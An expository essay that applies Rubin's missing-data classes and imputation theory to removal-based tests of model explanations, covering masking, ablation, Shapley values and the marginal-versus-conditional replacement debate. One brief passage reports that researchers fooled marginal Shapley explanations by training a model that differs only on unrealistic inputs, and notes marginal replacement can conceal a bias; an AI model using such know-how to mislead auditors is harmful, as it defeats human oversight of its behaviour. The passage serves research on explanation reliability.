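# Missing-data statistics as a framework for removal-based tests of model explanations

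## Removal tests and Rubin's account of missing data

A removal test deletes part of a machine-learning model's input or internal activity and measures how much the model's output changes. Researchers use these tests to learn what information a model depends on, and a larger change suggests that the deleted part mattered more. Most models cannot run with a gap, so researchers must fill it with another value. The change in output then reflects the new value as well as the loss of the old one. Statisticians face the same difficulty when people leave survey questions blank, and Donald Rubin gave a formal account of it in the 1970s.

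Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It assigns the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. An experimenter replaces "superb" with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a blank, and the probability falls to 0.45. The drop suggests that the classifier relied on "superb".

The same procedure works on a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Suppose a language model must continue "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", and the experimenter replaces the output of one attention head, a component that carries information between word positions, with zeros. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.80 to 0.30, the head appears to contribute to the answer. In both examples, the result could have another explanation. The classifier may respond oddly to mask tokens wherever they occur.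 The head may never output zeros in normal operation, in which case the rest of the network receives a signal unlike any in training.

If these deletions are treated as missing data, the standard statistical questions apply to them: why is the value missing, and what can replace it? No single paper appears to set out the whole framework. Its definitions and theorems come from the statistics of surveys and clinical trials, and its experiments come from work on explaining classifiers and on the internal components of neural networks. Much of the argument connecting the two is derived from the statistical definitions rather than taken from published results.

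### Notation

Let x = (x₁, …, x_d) be an input with d parts, such as words, image patches or columns of a table. The removal pattern R is a list of d ones and zeros, with 1 for a part that stays and 0 for a part that goes. For a particular pattern r, write o(x, r) for the values that remain visible. The replacement values are v, and the model f receives the filled-in input

x̃ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ v,

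which means x_j wherever r_j = 1 and v_j wherever r_j = 0. The result of the test is the difference f(x) − f(x̃), where f usually gives the model's probability or score for a label y. In the film review r is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), v₈ is the mask token and the difference is 0.45. For the attention head, x stands for the activations at one stage of the network and f for everything the network computes after that stage.

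The removal rule, P(R = r | x), is the procedure that chooses the pattern. It corresponds to what statisticians call the missingness mechanism, the process that causes some values in a dataset to be missing.

### Why a value is missing

Work on incomplete samples goes back to the 1930s, as Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, recounts. For decades most authors simply assumed that the gaps were harmless. Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, observed that they ignored the process behind the missing values, and set out to find when this was justified. The classification that grew out of his work has three classes:

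- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** P(R = r | x) = P(R = r) for every r and x. The pattern is independent of all the data.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** P(R = r | x) = P(R = r | x′) whenever o(x, r) = o(x′, r). Two records that agree on everything visible under r have the same chance of receiving r, whatever their hidden values.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** the MAR equality fails for some pattern and some pair of records. The chance of a pattern depends on hidden values even after the visible ones are known.

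The names are misleading, since data that are "missing at random" (MAR) may be missing for systematic reasons. Stef van Buuren's textbook section *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains more plainly that, under MAR, the probability that a value is missing is the same only within groups defined by the observed data.

Fan's example is a survey in which men withhold their weight more often than women do. To compare the three classes numerically, suppose the survey goes to 1,000 men, half of whom weigh 75 kg and half 95 kg, and to 1,000 women, half of whom weigh 60 kg and half 80 kg. Everyone states their gender. The true mean weight is 77.5 kg, and in each case below 1,400 people state their weight.

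| Mechanism | Who states a weight | Mean of the answers | Mean after giving men and women equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 70% of everyone | 77.5 kg | 77.5 kg |
| MAR | 50% of men and 90% of women, whatever they weigh | 75.4 kg | 77.5 kg |
| MNAR | 60% of lighter and 40% of heavier men; all lighter and 80% of heavier women | 73.9 kg | 75.9 kg |

Under MAR, the raw mean is wrong, but adjusting for gender, which is observed, corrects it. Under MNAR, the same adjustment leaves the estimate too low because heavier people are under-represented within each gender.

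Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention MCAR, and that authors had been using "MAR" for two different conditions. "Realised" MAR concerns only the pattern that occurred, while "everywhere" MAR concerns every pattern that could have occurred. Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print about a study in which a variable could have gone missing depending on its own value but did not. Heitjan called the data MAR, which was correct under the realised definition, and Diggle said they were not, which was correct under the everywhere definition. The formula above is the everywhere version. It suits removal tests better because an experimenter normally applies one rule to many inputs and cares about how it behaves on all of them.

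Seaman and colleagues also criticise the common shorthand P(R | x) = P(R | x_obs), which appears in Little and Rubin's standard textbook. The set of observed values depends on R, so conditioning on x_obs, taken literally, already reveals the missingness pattern. Comparing pairs of records avoids the problem.

The same definitions apply to removal rules. A rule that masks each word at random with probability 0.15 is MCAR. So is a rule that zeroes the same attention head on every prompt, because a fixed pattern cannot depend on the data. Any trouble with such a test must come from the replacement value. In a question-answering test, a rule is MAR if it always keeps the question and masks sentences of the passage at a rate that depends on the type of question. A rule that masks every adjective is MNAR because the pattern depends on the words it hides, and anyone who knows the rule can infer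 that each blank was an adjective. Rules that remove the words with the highest importance scores are usually MNAR too. The pattern such a rule produces can help predict the label beyond what the kept words predict, a fault called encoding.

### Ignorability

The practical value of the classification lies in what an analyst may leave out. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate θ, the parameters of the distribution p_θ(x) that produced the data, and let g_φ(r | x) be a model of the missingness mechanism with its own parameters φ. The likelihood of one incomplete record averages over everything the hidden values might have been:

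L(θ, φ) = ∫ p_θ(x) g_φ(r | x) dx_hidden.

Under MAR, g_φ has the same value for every candidate hidden value, so it moves outside the integral:

L(θ, φ) = g_φ(r | o(x, r)) × ∫ p_θ(x) dx_hidden.

The first factor does not contain θ. If θ and φ are also "distinct", meaning that the value of one places no restriction on the other, the analyst can drop that factor and estimate θ from the visible values alone, and the mechanism is called ignorable. This is the central result of Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) for likelihood and Bayesian methods. For inference from the sampling distribution of an arbitrary statistic, Rubin also required the observed data to be "observed at random", which together with MAR amounts to the realised form of MCAR. In the survey, the plain mean of the answers is correct only under MCAR, whereas a likelihood analysis that includes gender also works under MAR.

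An equivalent statement of MAR is more useful for removal tests. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that a mechanism is MAR if and only if the hidden values, given the visible ones, have the same distribution in every pattern as overall. An analyst can therefore learn that distribution from records where the value is present and use it where the value is absent. Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data*, call this the key insight behind modern imputation, which fills gaps with estimated values.

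Under MAR, incomplete records can still differ from complete ones. In the MAR survey, men are 83% of those who withheld their weight and 36% of those who stated it, although weight within each gender has the same distribution in both groups. Such shifts complicate the argument when several variables have missing values. *What is a good imputation under MAR missingness?* (2024) proves that the distribution needed to fill one variable is still identifiable under MAR in the simplified case where all the other variables already have correct values.

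In a removal test, the ignorability theorem shows when the experimenter can learn replacement values from complete inputs without also modelling the removal rule. It cannot show that f(x) − f(x̃) measures anything of interest, because the experimenter usually holds the model f fixed and does not estimate θ.

### Why statisticians cannot test for MAR

Observed data can refute MCAR. If men skip a question more often than women, the data are not missing completely at random, and a regression of the missingness indicator on the observed variables will reveal this. But no analysis of the observed data alone can distinguish MAR from MNAR, as *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (2019) explains.

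The survey shows why. In the MNAR case, 300 men report 75 kg and 200 report 95 kg. A different population, with 600 men of 75 kg and 400 of 95 kg, would give the same answers if exactly half of each group responded, but the mechanism would then be MAR. The mean weight of men is 85 kg in the first population and 83 kg in the second, and the returned questionnaires provide no evidence for one figure over the other.

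Molenberghs and colleagues prove that every missing-not-at-random (MNAR) model fitted to data has a missing-at-random (MAR) counterpart that fits the observed data equally well. To construct it, they rewrite the MNAR model as a separate distribution for each missingness pattern. Each distribution contains a factor that describes the hidden values given the visible ones, and they replace this factor with the one that MAR requires. Both factors integrate to one over the hidden values, so the replacement changes the predictions for the hidden values but not the fit to the observed data. A statistical test of MAR against MNAR therefore depends on a family of models that the data cannot verify.

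Van Buuren, in *6.2 Ignorable or nonignorable?*, suggests either adding variables that might explain the missing values and so bring the missingness mechanism closer to MAR, or fitting an explicitly nonignorable model and varying its critical assumptions.

### Ways to fill a gap

Each standard method of imputation has a known fault and a counterpart among removal tests. The simplest method fills in a constant, usually zero. According to Fan, this assumes that the later analysis is robust to missing values, which is plausible only when few are missing. A constant can also be ambiguous, as in gene-expression data, where a zero may mean that the gene was inactive or that the equipment did not fully detect its transcripts. The equivalents in removal tests are mask tokens, black pixels and zero ablation, which sets an internal component to zero.

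Mean imputation replaces every missing value with the average of the observed values. In *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*, another section of his textbook, van Buuren applies it to daily air-quality readings in which about a quarter of the ozone values are missing. The standard deviation of ozone falls from 33 to 28.7, and its correlation with solar radiation from 0.35 to 0.30. The method leaves the mean unbiased under MCAR but biases almost every other estimate. Mean ablation, its counterpart inside a network, has a further risk because a model processes individual inputs, not averages. For example, if a feature is −1 or 1 with equal frequency and f(x) = x², then f equals 1 on every real input but 0 on the mean.

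The missing-value indicator method fills the gap with zero and adds R to the analysis as an extra variable. Under some further conditions, it can give an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect in a randomised trial where only a baseline measurement is incomplete. Van Buuren reports that in other settings it can severely bias regression estimates, even under MCAR and with little missing data. A mask token is somewhat similar, since it fills a position and marks it as blank.

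Hot deck imputation fills in a missing value by copying one from another record, the donor. Its attraction is that every filled-in value is one that somebody really gave. Andridge and Little (2010), in *A Review of Hot Deck Imputation for Survey Non-response*, describe the donor as a "similar" unit. They report that the method's theory is less developed than that of other methods and that there is no consensus on how best to apply it. The 2025 review *Missing data in ecology* adds that it can perform badly with small samples or highly skewed data.

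If the analyst draws the donor at random from all records, the result is marginal replacement, which ignores the kept parts of the input and can produce combinations that never occur, such as a toddler's age with an adult's weight. Matching the donor on the kept parts comes closer to conditional replacement. The analyst faces the same choice in activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on another input.

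Conditional replacement can also use a predictive model. Plain regression imputation inserts the most likely value given the visible ones, and van Buuren considers it probably the most dangerous of the simple methods. In the air-quality data, it raises the correlation from 0.35 to 0.39 because every imputed point lies on the regression line. Adding a random error to each prediction turns it into a conditional draw, which preserves correlations if the model is correct. A wrong model produces wrong draws. For example, one of van Buuren's imputed ozone concentrations is negative.

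When any of these methods produces only one completed dataset, the analysis treats guesses as measurements and reports too little uncertainty. Multiple imputation makes several conditional draws for each gap, analyses each completed dataset separately and pools the results with formulas known as Rubin's rules. However, the draws usually come from a model that assumes MAR, and making more of them does not correct the error if that assumption is false. In the MNAR survey, the men who withheld their weight average 87 kg, but imputations based on the men who answered would average 83 kg, however many datasets the analyst creates.

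### A mechanism that the analyst chooses

In a removal test, the experimenter chooses the removal rule and knows every value it removes. P(R = r | x) is code that anyone with access can read and run, whereas in a survey it is a hypothesis about how respondents behave. Whether a rule is MCAR, MAR or MNAR can therefore be checked. For example, the experimenter can change one hidden word while holding the visible ones constant and see whether the probability of the pattern changes. The argument of Molenberghs and colleagues does not apply here, because it depends on the hidden values being unavailable. The experimenter can also compare the replacement values with the originals.

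The nearest statistical precedent is the "mask-and-impute" operation in *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025). They take fully observed records, hide the entries that are missing in another group of records, and fill them in with the prediction model used for that group. They can then measure the model's error by comparing its predictions with the hidden values. In the simplest case, the estimate of a population mean is the average prediction for people without an observed outcome, minus the average amount by which predictions exceed the truth among people with one. The precedent is only partial because the researchers did not create the original gaps, and for those they have to assume that the data are missing at random (MAR).

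Finding that a removal rule is MNAR identifies a problem but does not fix it, and even an MCAR rule can use a replacement value that was absent from the model's training data.

Survey imputation and removal tests also have different purposes. A survey statistician wants to recover what is lost, so a better imputation makes for a better analysis. Van Buuren remarks that when the visible data predict a missing value almost perfectly, no information was really missing. In a removal test, a perfect imputation would restore the original input, so the output would not change even if the model relied heavily on the removed part. The standards for a good imputation therefore do not automatically apply to replacement values.

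### Explaining models whose data really are incomplete

A separate body of research deals with explaining models when the data already had gaps. Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai (2019), in *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models*, give the example of a model that predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital. The explanation lists the patient's albumin level, a laboratory value, as the third most important factor, but nobody had measured it and the software had imputed the value. They warn that an explanation citing a low imputed level of troponin, a protein that doctors measure when they suspect a heart attack, could lead a physician to rule out a cardiac event that no one had tested for.

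Later studies measured how much imputation alters explanations. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features according to each feature's average contribution across subsets of the others. The choice of imputation method changed these values, and the method with the lowest prediction error did not necessarily give the most accurate Shapley values.

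Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested whether confidence intervals around such explanations can be trusted. They deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values from simulated data, imputed them, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times to see how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value. Single imputation understated the variance, and in most cases only multiple imputation came close to 95%. They then removed 40% of the values from a red wine dataset, completely at random. The model's mean squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with multiple imputation and 0.48 with mean imputation. Although mean imputation increased the error only modestly, it greatly understated the importance of alcohol, the strongest predictor of quality.

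In these studies, imputation changes the model's training data, and the reasons for gaps in hospital records are generally unknown. A removal test, by contrast, usually starts with a trained model and a complete input. The two problems can still occur together in permutation importance, one of the measures Golchian and Wright examined. It shuffles a feature's values among records and measures the rise in prediction error, so it is a removal test with randomly chosen donors. If the dataset has already been imputed, some of the donors' values are imputed too.

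## What a removal test estimates

Permutation importance removes a feature by shuffling it, and the film-review test removes a word by masking it. Researchers describe both results as the effect of removal, but the procedures measure different quantities. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 explanation methods, which remove features in 14 different ways. Most of these 14 ways compute or approximate one of three quantities.

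### Three meanings of removal

Let K be the set of features that the experimenter keeps and M the set that the experimenter removes. Any of the following could take the place of f(x) once the features in M are gone:

- **The output at a stated replacement value:** f(x_K, v_M). This is f(x̃), the output on the filled-in input.
- **The average output given the kept features:** E[f(X) | X_K = x_K]. This is the model's mean output over all inputs in the population that share the kept values.
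- **The best prediction of the label from the kept features:** E[Y | X_K = x_K], where Y is the true label. If Y is coded 0 or 1, this is the probability that it equals 1.

The output at a stated replacement value concerns only the model, and computing it requires f, x and v but no dataset. The average output also depends on how the features vary together, so it can change with the population even if the model stays the same. The best prediction of the label depends only on the data, since f does not appear in the formula.

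A small example shows how they differ. Let two features be standardised (mean 0, variance 1) and jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, so E[X₁ | X₂ = x₂] = 0.8x₂. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. The label is X₂ plus random noise, so the model uses X₁ as a proxy for X₂. The input is (1, 1), and the replacement value is 0, the mean of each feature.

| Features kept | Output at replacement value 0 | Average output given the kept features | Best prediction of the label |
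|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing x₁ lowers the result by 1, 0.2 or 0, depending on the column. The average output falls only slightly because a high x₂ makes a high x₁ likely. The best prediction does not fall, since x₁ adds no information about the label once x₂ is known.

If the label were X₁ plus noise, the last two columns would be identical. They always agree when the model is optimal, meaning that f(x) = E[Y | X = x], because averaging f over the removed features then gives E[Y | X_K = x_K]. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) illustrated this with survey data on drug use. The feature importance they computed from a single classifier's average outputs agreed with the importance they obtained by retraining a classifier on every subset of the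 ten features. Covert and colleagues call the assumption of an optimal model optimistic. The assumption fails for the model in the table, and one cannot tell from the average output that this model uses the wrong feature.

Marginal replacement draws v from the dataset without regard to the kept features and gives E[f(x_K, X_M)]. This is an average of outputs at stated replacement values, and the data only supply those values. In the example, it produces the same numbers as the first column because f is linear and the features have mean 0.

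Covert and colleagues also require that the result stay the same when the removed values change, and they describe a function with this property as a way to accommodate missing data. Blurring part of an image does not meet this requirement because a large object, such as a mountain, remains visible. The tabular version of LIME, a popular explanation method, also fails because it replaces a categorical value with a different one, so the replacement depends on the original value.

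### Shapley values

Removing one feature at a time can understate the importance of features that overlap, because each covers for the loss of the other. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members, deals with this by considering every subset. Let F(K) be whichever quantity the experimenter has chosen, with the features in K kept. The Shapley value of feature i is

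φᵢ = Σ [|K|! (d − |K| − 1)! / d!] × [F(K ∪ {i}) − F(K)],

where the sum runs over every set K that does not contain i. In words, one starts with no features, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in F at the moment when i arrives. The values of all the features add up to the difference between F with everything kept and F with nothing kept.

Two features can arrive in only two orders, so

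φ₁ = ½[F({1}) − F(∅)] + ½[F({1, 2}) − F({2})].

Conditional replacement, which uses the average output given the kept features, gives φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 and φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4. Marginal replacement gives φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0. If F is the best prediction of the label, the values are 0.4 and 0.6.

Under conditional replacement, x₂ therefore receives 40% of the credit for the output, even though the model does not use x₂ to compute it. All of this credit comes from the ordering in which x₂ is added before x₁, when it provides information about x₁. Removing x₂ alone while keeping x₁ does not change the output under any form of replacement.

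### The argument for marginal replacement

Much of the dispute over these numbers concerns SHAP, a widely used method and software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. They defined removal by the conditional average. Because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, they used marginal replacement as an approximation, and other researchers began to look for better ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation was correct and the definition was wrong. Their argument runs as follows:

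1. The task is to explain an algorithm's output, and the algorithm's inputs cause that output. This is true whatever the causal relations among the features in the outside world.
2. The inputs are distinct from the true features of the person or object. A clerk can type a different income into a bank's program without changing what the applicant earns.
3. To find out what the kept inputs contribute, one sets them to their values x_K and leaves the other inputs unaffected.
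4. Setting an input, unlike observing it, provides no information about the others. Typing in a high income does not make the applicant any older. The other inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, including the correlations among themselves.
5. The expected output is then E[f(x_K, X_M)], which is marginal replacement.

In Judea Pearl's notation, the result is E[output | do(X_K = x_K)], where "do" means that the values are set rather than just observed. Janzing and colleagues support the argument with an extreme version of the example above, in which two binary features are always equal and the model again returns x₁. At the input (1, 1), conditional replacement gives each feature a Shapley value of ¼, although x₂ has no effect on the output.

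The derivation is sound if keeping a feature means setting it. The conditional average answers a different question, which is what output to expect after learning the feature's value. A reader could also accept every step of the derivation and still object that the model's behaviour on the resulting inputs is irrelevant or unreliable.

### The objection from impossible inputs

In the example, x₁ has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6 among real inputs with x₂ = 1. About one marginal draw in six falls below −1, more than three of these standard deviations below the mean. Only about one in 740 real inputs with x₂ = 1 falls that low. This does no harm when f(x) = x₁, but a neural network may behave erratically on such inputs because its training did not constrain it there. The problem is worse for images. Frye and colleagues show a handwritten digit with some pixels kept and the others copied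 from random images, and the results do not look like digits.

They also ran a test on artificial data with a known answer. Each of 10,000 records had 20 features that normally agreed with one another, apart from noise. In 1% of the records, the outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest. A detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the five largest Shapley values. Marginal replacement failed in a quarter of cases when noise was lowest and in two-thirds when it was highest, while conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement mixes values from different records, which breaks the normal agreement among features and creates new outliers. This result is awkward for Janzing and colleagues, who name outliers as a case where such explanations are especially interesting.

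In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and fine-tuned versions made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. Marginal replacement gave sex an importance of zero in the fine-tuned version, whereas conditional replacement produced similar explanations for both. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal replacement can conceal a bias. However, zero may be the right answer if the question is whether changing the entry for sex would change the prediction. An auditor who suspects that the network infers sex from other entries needs conditional replacement, though it cannot show whether the network uses the entry for sex itself.

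*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and finds serious problems on both sides. Conditional replacement requires another model of how the features are related. Marginal replacement tests the model on inputs outside its training distribution, which also makes deception possible. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) recounts how researchers manipulated marginal explanations by training a model that differs from the original only on unrealistic inputs.

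Conditional replacement also has a weakness, since its results can change when the model does not. If the correlation in the example were −0.8, the Shapley values at (1, 1) would be 1.4 and −0.4, so the unused feature would appear to push the output down. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that the sign can reverse in this way between two valid datasets. It also proves that adding m − 1 redundant copies of a feature divides its credit by m, even if the classifier never uses the copies.

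### Explaining a model or explaining data

Covert and colleagues defend conditional replacement with a uniqueness theorem. They treat a classifier's output as an estimate of P(Y | X = x), so the output after removal estimates P(Y | X_K = x_K), where K is the set of features kept. The laws of probability relate these estimates through the distribution of the inputs, and for a given distribution, only the conditional average is consistent with those laws. Replacing removed features with constants is also consistent with them, but only for an imaginary population in which every feature is independent of the others and always equals its constant.

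Simpler methods can approximate the conditional average. Marginal replacement is exact if the features are independent, and filling in the mean is exact if the model is also linear.

The theorem does not refute Janzing and colleagues, because it treats the output of f as a statement of probability about the world, whereas they treat it as the product of a mechanism. A trained classifier's output is both, so the choice between these views depends on what the experimenter wants to learn.

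*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reaches this conclusion with two experiments. In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, then set the features to their means in each order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because the marginal Shapley value of feature i in a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how much the output falls when feature i is set to its mean. The experiment shows that marginal values suit an applicant who wants a different decision from this particular model.

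The second experiment used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The researchers fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional values also gave credit to genes that the regression had dropped. Marginal values did about as well once the researchers switched to Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

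They also found that conditional values depend on which features the experimenter lists. A linear model predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When the researchers added body mass index to the explanation, it received some of the credit and the other features received less, although it was not an input to the model.

Several proposals try to combine the two approaches. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the intervention but evaluate the model only on realistic inputs. Two of the three had co-written the original argument for marginal replacement, and they now criticise marginal methods for depending on the model's behaviour outside the data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how the features affect one another, so setting one feature changes those it causes. *Beyond Shapley Values*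 (2025) reports work that replaces conditional averages with a different projection that accounts for dependence among the features.

Recent work has not settled the dispute. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops a conditional method but writes that it would be wrong to present it as the only defensible choice, because the conditional and marginal approaches have different targets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs. It is also unclear which approach is standard in practice. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, while Gnasso notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one.

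The clarity of an explanation is a poor guide to choosing how to replace removed features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found explanations clearest when the method drew each removed feature's value independently, which produces even less realistic inputs than ordinary marginal replacement.

### Potential outcomes as missing data

In the statistics of experiments, an effect is the difference between two potential outcomes. A patient who may or may not take a drug has the potential outcomes Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and the drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. In *Causal Inference*, Ding and Li (2017) therefore describe causal inference as inherently a missing-data problem, in which the treatment assignment determines which outcome is missing.

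Each of Rubin's three classes of missing data corresponds to a way of assigning the drug. If a coin toss decides who gets it, the unseen outcomes are missing completely at random (MCAR). If assignment depends only on recorded characteristics, such as age, they are generally missing at random (MAR). If doctors favour patients who seem likely to recover, for reasons nobody records, the unseen outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR).

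In a survey, some people answer both of two questions, so the analyst can see how the answers are related. Ding and Li also point out that the analyst cannot do this with potential outcomes, because no patient ever reveals both. If half of the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half. A perfect randomised trial identifies the average effect, which is zero in both cases, but cannot show which case is true.

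Conversely, researchers have increasingly recast missing-data problems as causal inference problems over the past decade, according to *Causal inference amid missingness-specific independencies and mechanism shifts* (2025).

### When both outcomes can be run

This restriction doesn't apply to a network with fixed weights. The experimenter can run the film-review classifier on the original sentence, run it again with "superb" masked, and obtain both outcomes, 0.90 and 0.45, for the same input. This requires no randomisation, and no hidden confounder can explain the difference. Over many inputs, the experimenter can also count how often masking raises the output and how often it lowers it, which is impossible in a trial of the drug.

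This advantage applies only to the model's outputs on inputs that the experimenter can construct. Computing the conditional average requires an estimate of how the removed features are distributed given the kept ones, perhaps from a generative model, and finding the best prediction of the label requires labelled data. Both therefore involve the usual problems of statistical estimation.

The notation Y(1) and Y(0) also assumes, as Ding and Li explain, that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome and that a treatment does not come in different versions. Separate runs of a network satisfy the first requirement as long as they share no memory. "Removed" violates the second until the experimenter states a replacement value, because a mask token, a blank space and the word "dull" each produce their own potential outcome. All three outcomes can be computed exactly, so the effects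 are identified, but it is harder to interpret them and decide which comparison, if any, should be called "the effect of removing 'superb'".

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, where they hold that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems too strong for a fully specified intervention, because the experimenter can carry it out and observe the result. Their own example allows the conclusion that a particular change would have caused a refusal in a particular run. Their warning does apply to claims about concepts. An edit to a network's activations that changes the output may not have changed only "sentiment" or "refusal", and rerunning the network does not reveal what the edited activations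 represent.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish what changed under an intervention from why that change identifies a mechanism. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined closely had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. They chose the papers deliberately, so the count does not measure how common the omission is.

A partial remedy is to state the quantity in full before measuring it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the result of an ablation or patching experiment as the average of a score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. In the notation used here, one such average is

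E[f(X) − f(X_K, V_M)],

where the experimenter specifies where the inputs X and the replacement values V come from. Two laboratories that use different replacement values can then see that they have measured different things.

Even a fully specified effect can mislead when another feature can produce the same output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that tests of this kind systematically miss causes when several similar ones are present together. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), the input is (1, 1), and the replacement value is 0, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The individual effects are correctly measured as zero, even though the output depends entirely on the two features together.

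## When the choice of what to remove reveals the answer

In the examples so far, the experimenter decides which features to remove without looking at the input. Many explanation methods instead analyse the complete input, keep the parts that seem to matter most and remove the rest. The result then contains information both in the values of the kept parts and in which parts the method kept. If the choice of parts helps to predict the label, a removal test can overstate the predictive power of the kept values.

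*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a medical example. An explanation method receives a patient's complete record and must select one item that distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. It selects the patient's height when the record makes pneumonia likely, and hair colour otherwise. Neither is a sign of pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can make the diagnosis from which item was selected as accurately as from the complete record.

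### Classifying removal rules

Rubin's classes depend on which values can affect the removal pattern. The table applies them to common kinds of removal rule.

| Removal rule | What the pattern depends on | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks, or the same component removed from every input | Nothing in the input | MCAR |
| Features revealed one at a time, with every choice based on values already revealed | Kept values only | MAR |
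| Keeping the k features with the highest attribution scores on the full input | Kept and removed values | Usually MNAR |
| Any rule that uses the true label | The label, and perhaps the input | MNAR once the label counts as a hidden variable |

*Marformer* (2026), which presents a neural network for predicting missing values, points out that MCAR allows some variables to be missing more often than others and their gaps to be correlated. So an experimenter can remove the corners of images more often than the centre, or remove whole blocks of neighbouring pixels, as long as the choice does not depend on the image.

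Revealing features one at a time has a counterpart called active feature acquisition, in which a program or a person obtains measurements in sequence, as a doctor does when ordering tests. *Marformer* observes that the resulting data are always MAR, because the procedure has no access to values it has not yet acquired. To see why, suppose a rule reveals a patient's temperature, then a chest X-ray, and then stops. The probability of this sequence is

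P(temperature first) × P(X-ray next | temperature) × P(stop | temperature, X-ray).

Every factor depends only on values that are visible at the end. If several sequences lead to the same pattern, the pattern's probability is the sum of theirs, which still depends only on visible values. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023) uses a simpler form of MAR, in which the pattern depends on a fixed set of features that every record contains. The question-answering rule that always keeps the question has this form.

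The MAR condition is easy to break by accident. Many programs build an explanation by trying each remaining feature in turn and adding the one that raises the model's score most. Each choice also depends on the values of the features that were tried and rejected, so the rule is in general MNAR. The same is true of programs that start with the full input and repeatedly remove the least important feature.

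Rules based on attribution scores show this problem most clearly. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, with a replacement value of 0, so that each feature's attribution score equals its value. A rule that keeps the higher-scoring feature turns (5, 3) into (5, 0). If x₂ had been 8, the rule would have kept x₂ instead. The missingness pattern therefore depends on the removed value, and anyone who knows the rule can infer that this value was below 5. The exception is a method that ranks the features in the same order for every input, because its pattern is constant and therefore MCAR.

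Some methods train a neural network, called a selector, to choose the features. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022) describe the pattern of selected features as a random variable whose distribution the selector computes from the complete input. They borrow the terms "single imputation" and "multiple imputation" from the missing-data literature for the replacement values, but they do not classify the selector's choices as MCAR, MAR or MNAR. By Rubin's definition, these choices are usually MNAR.

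Rules that use the true label need separate treatment because the definitions of the three classes cover only x. Suppose the label y is a coin toss unrelated to the input, and the rule keeps x₁ if y = 1 and x₂ if y = 0. The pattern is independent of x, so the rule counts as MCAR, yet the pattern reveals the label with certainty. The test measures how well the kept parts predict the label, so we can add the label to the list of variables and treat it as always hidden, which makes the rule MNAR.

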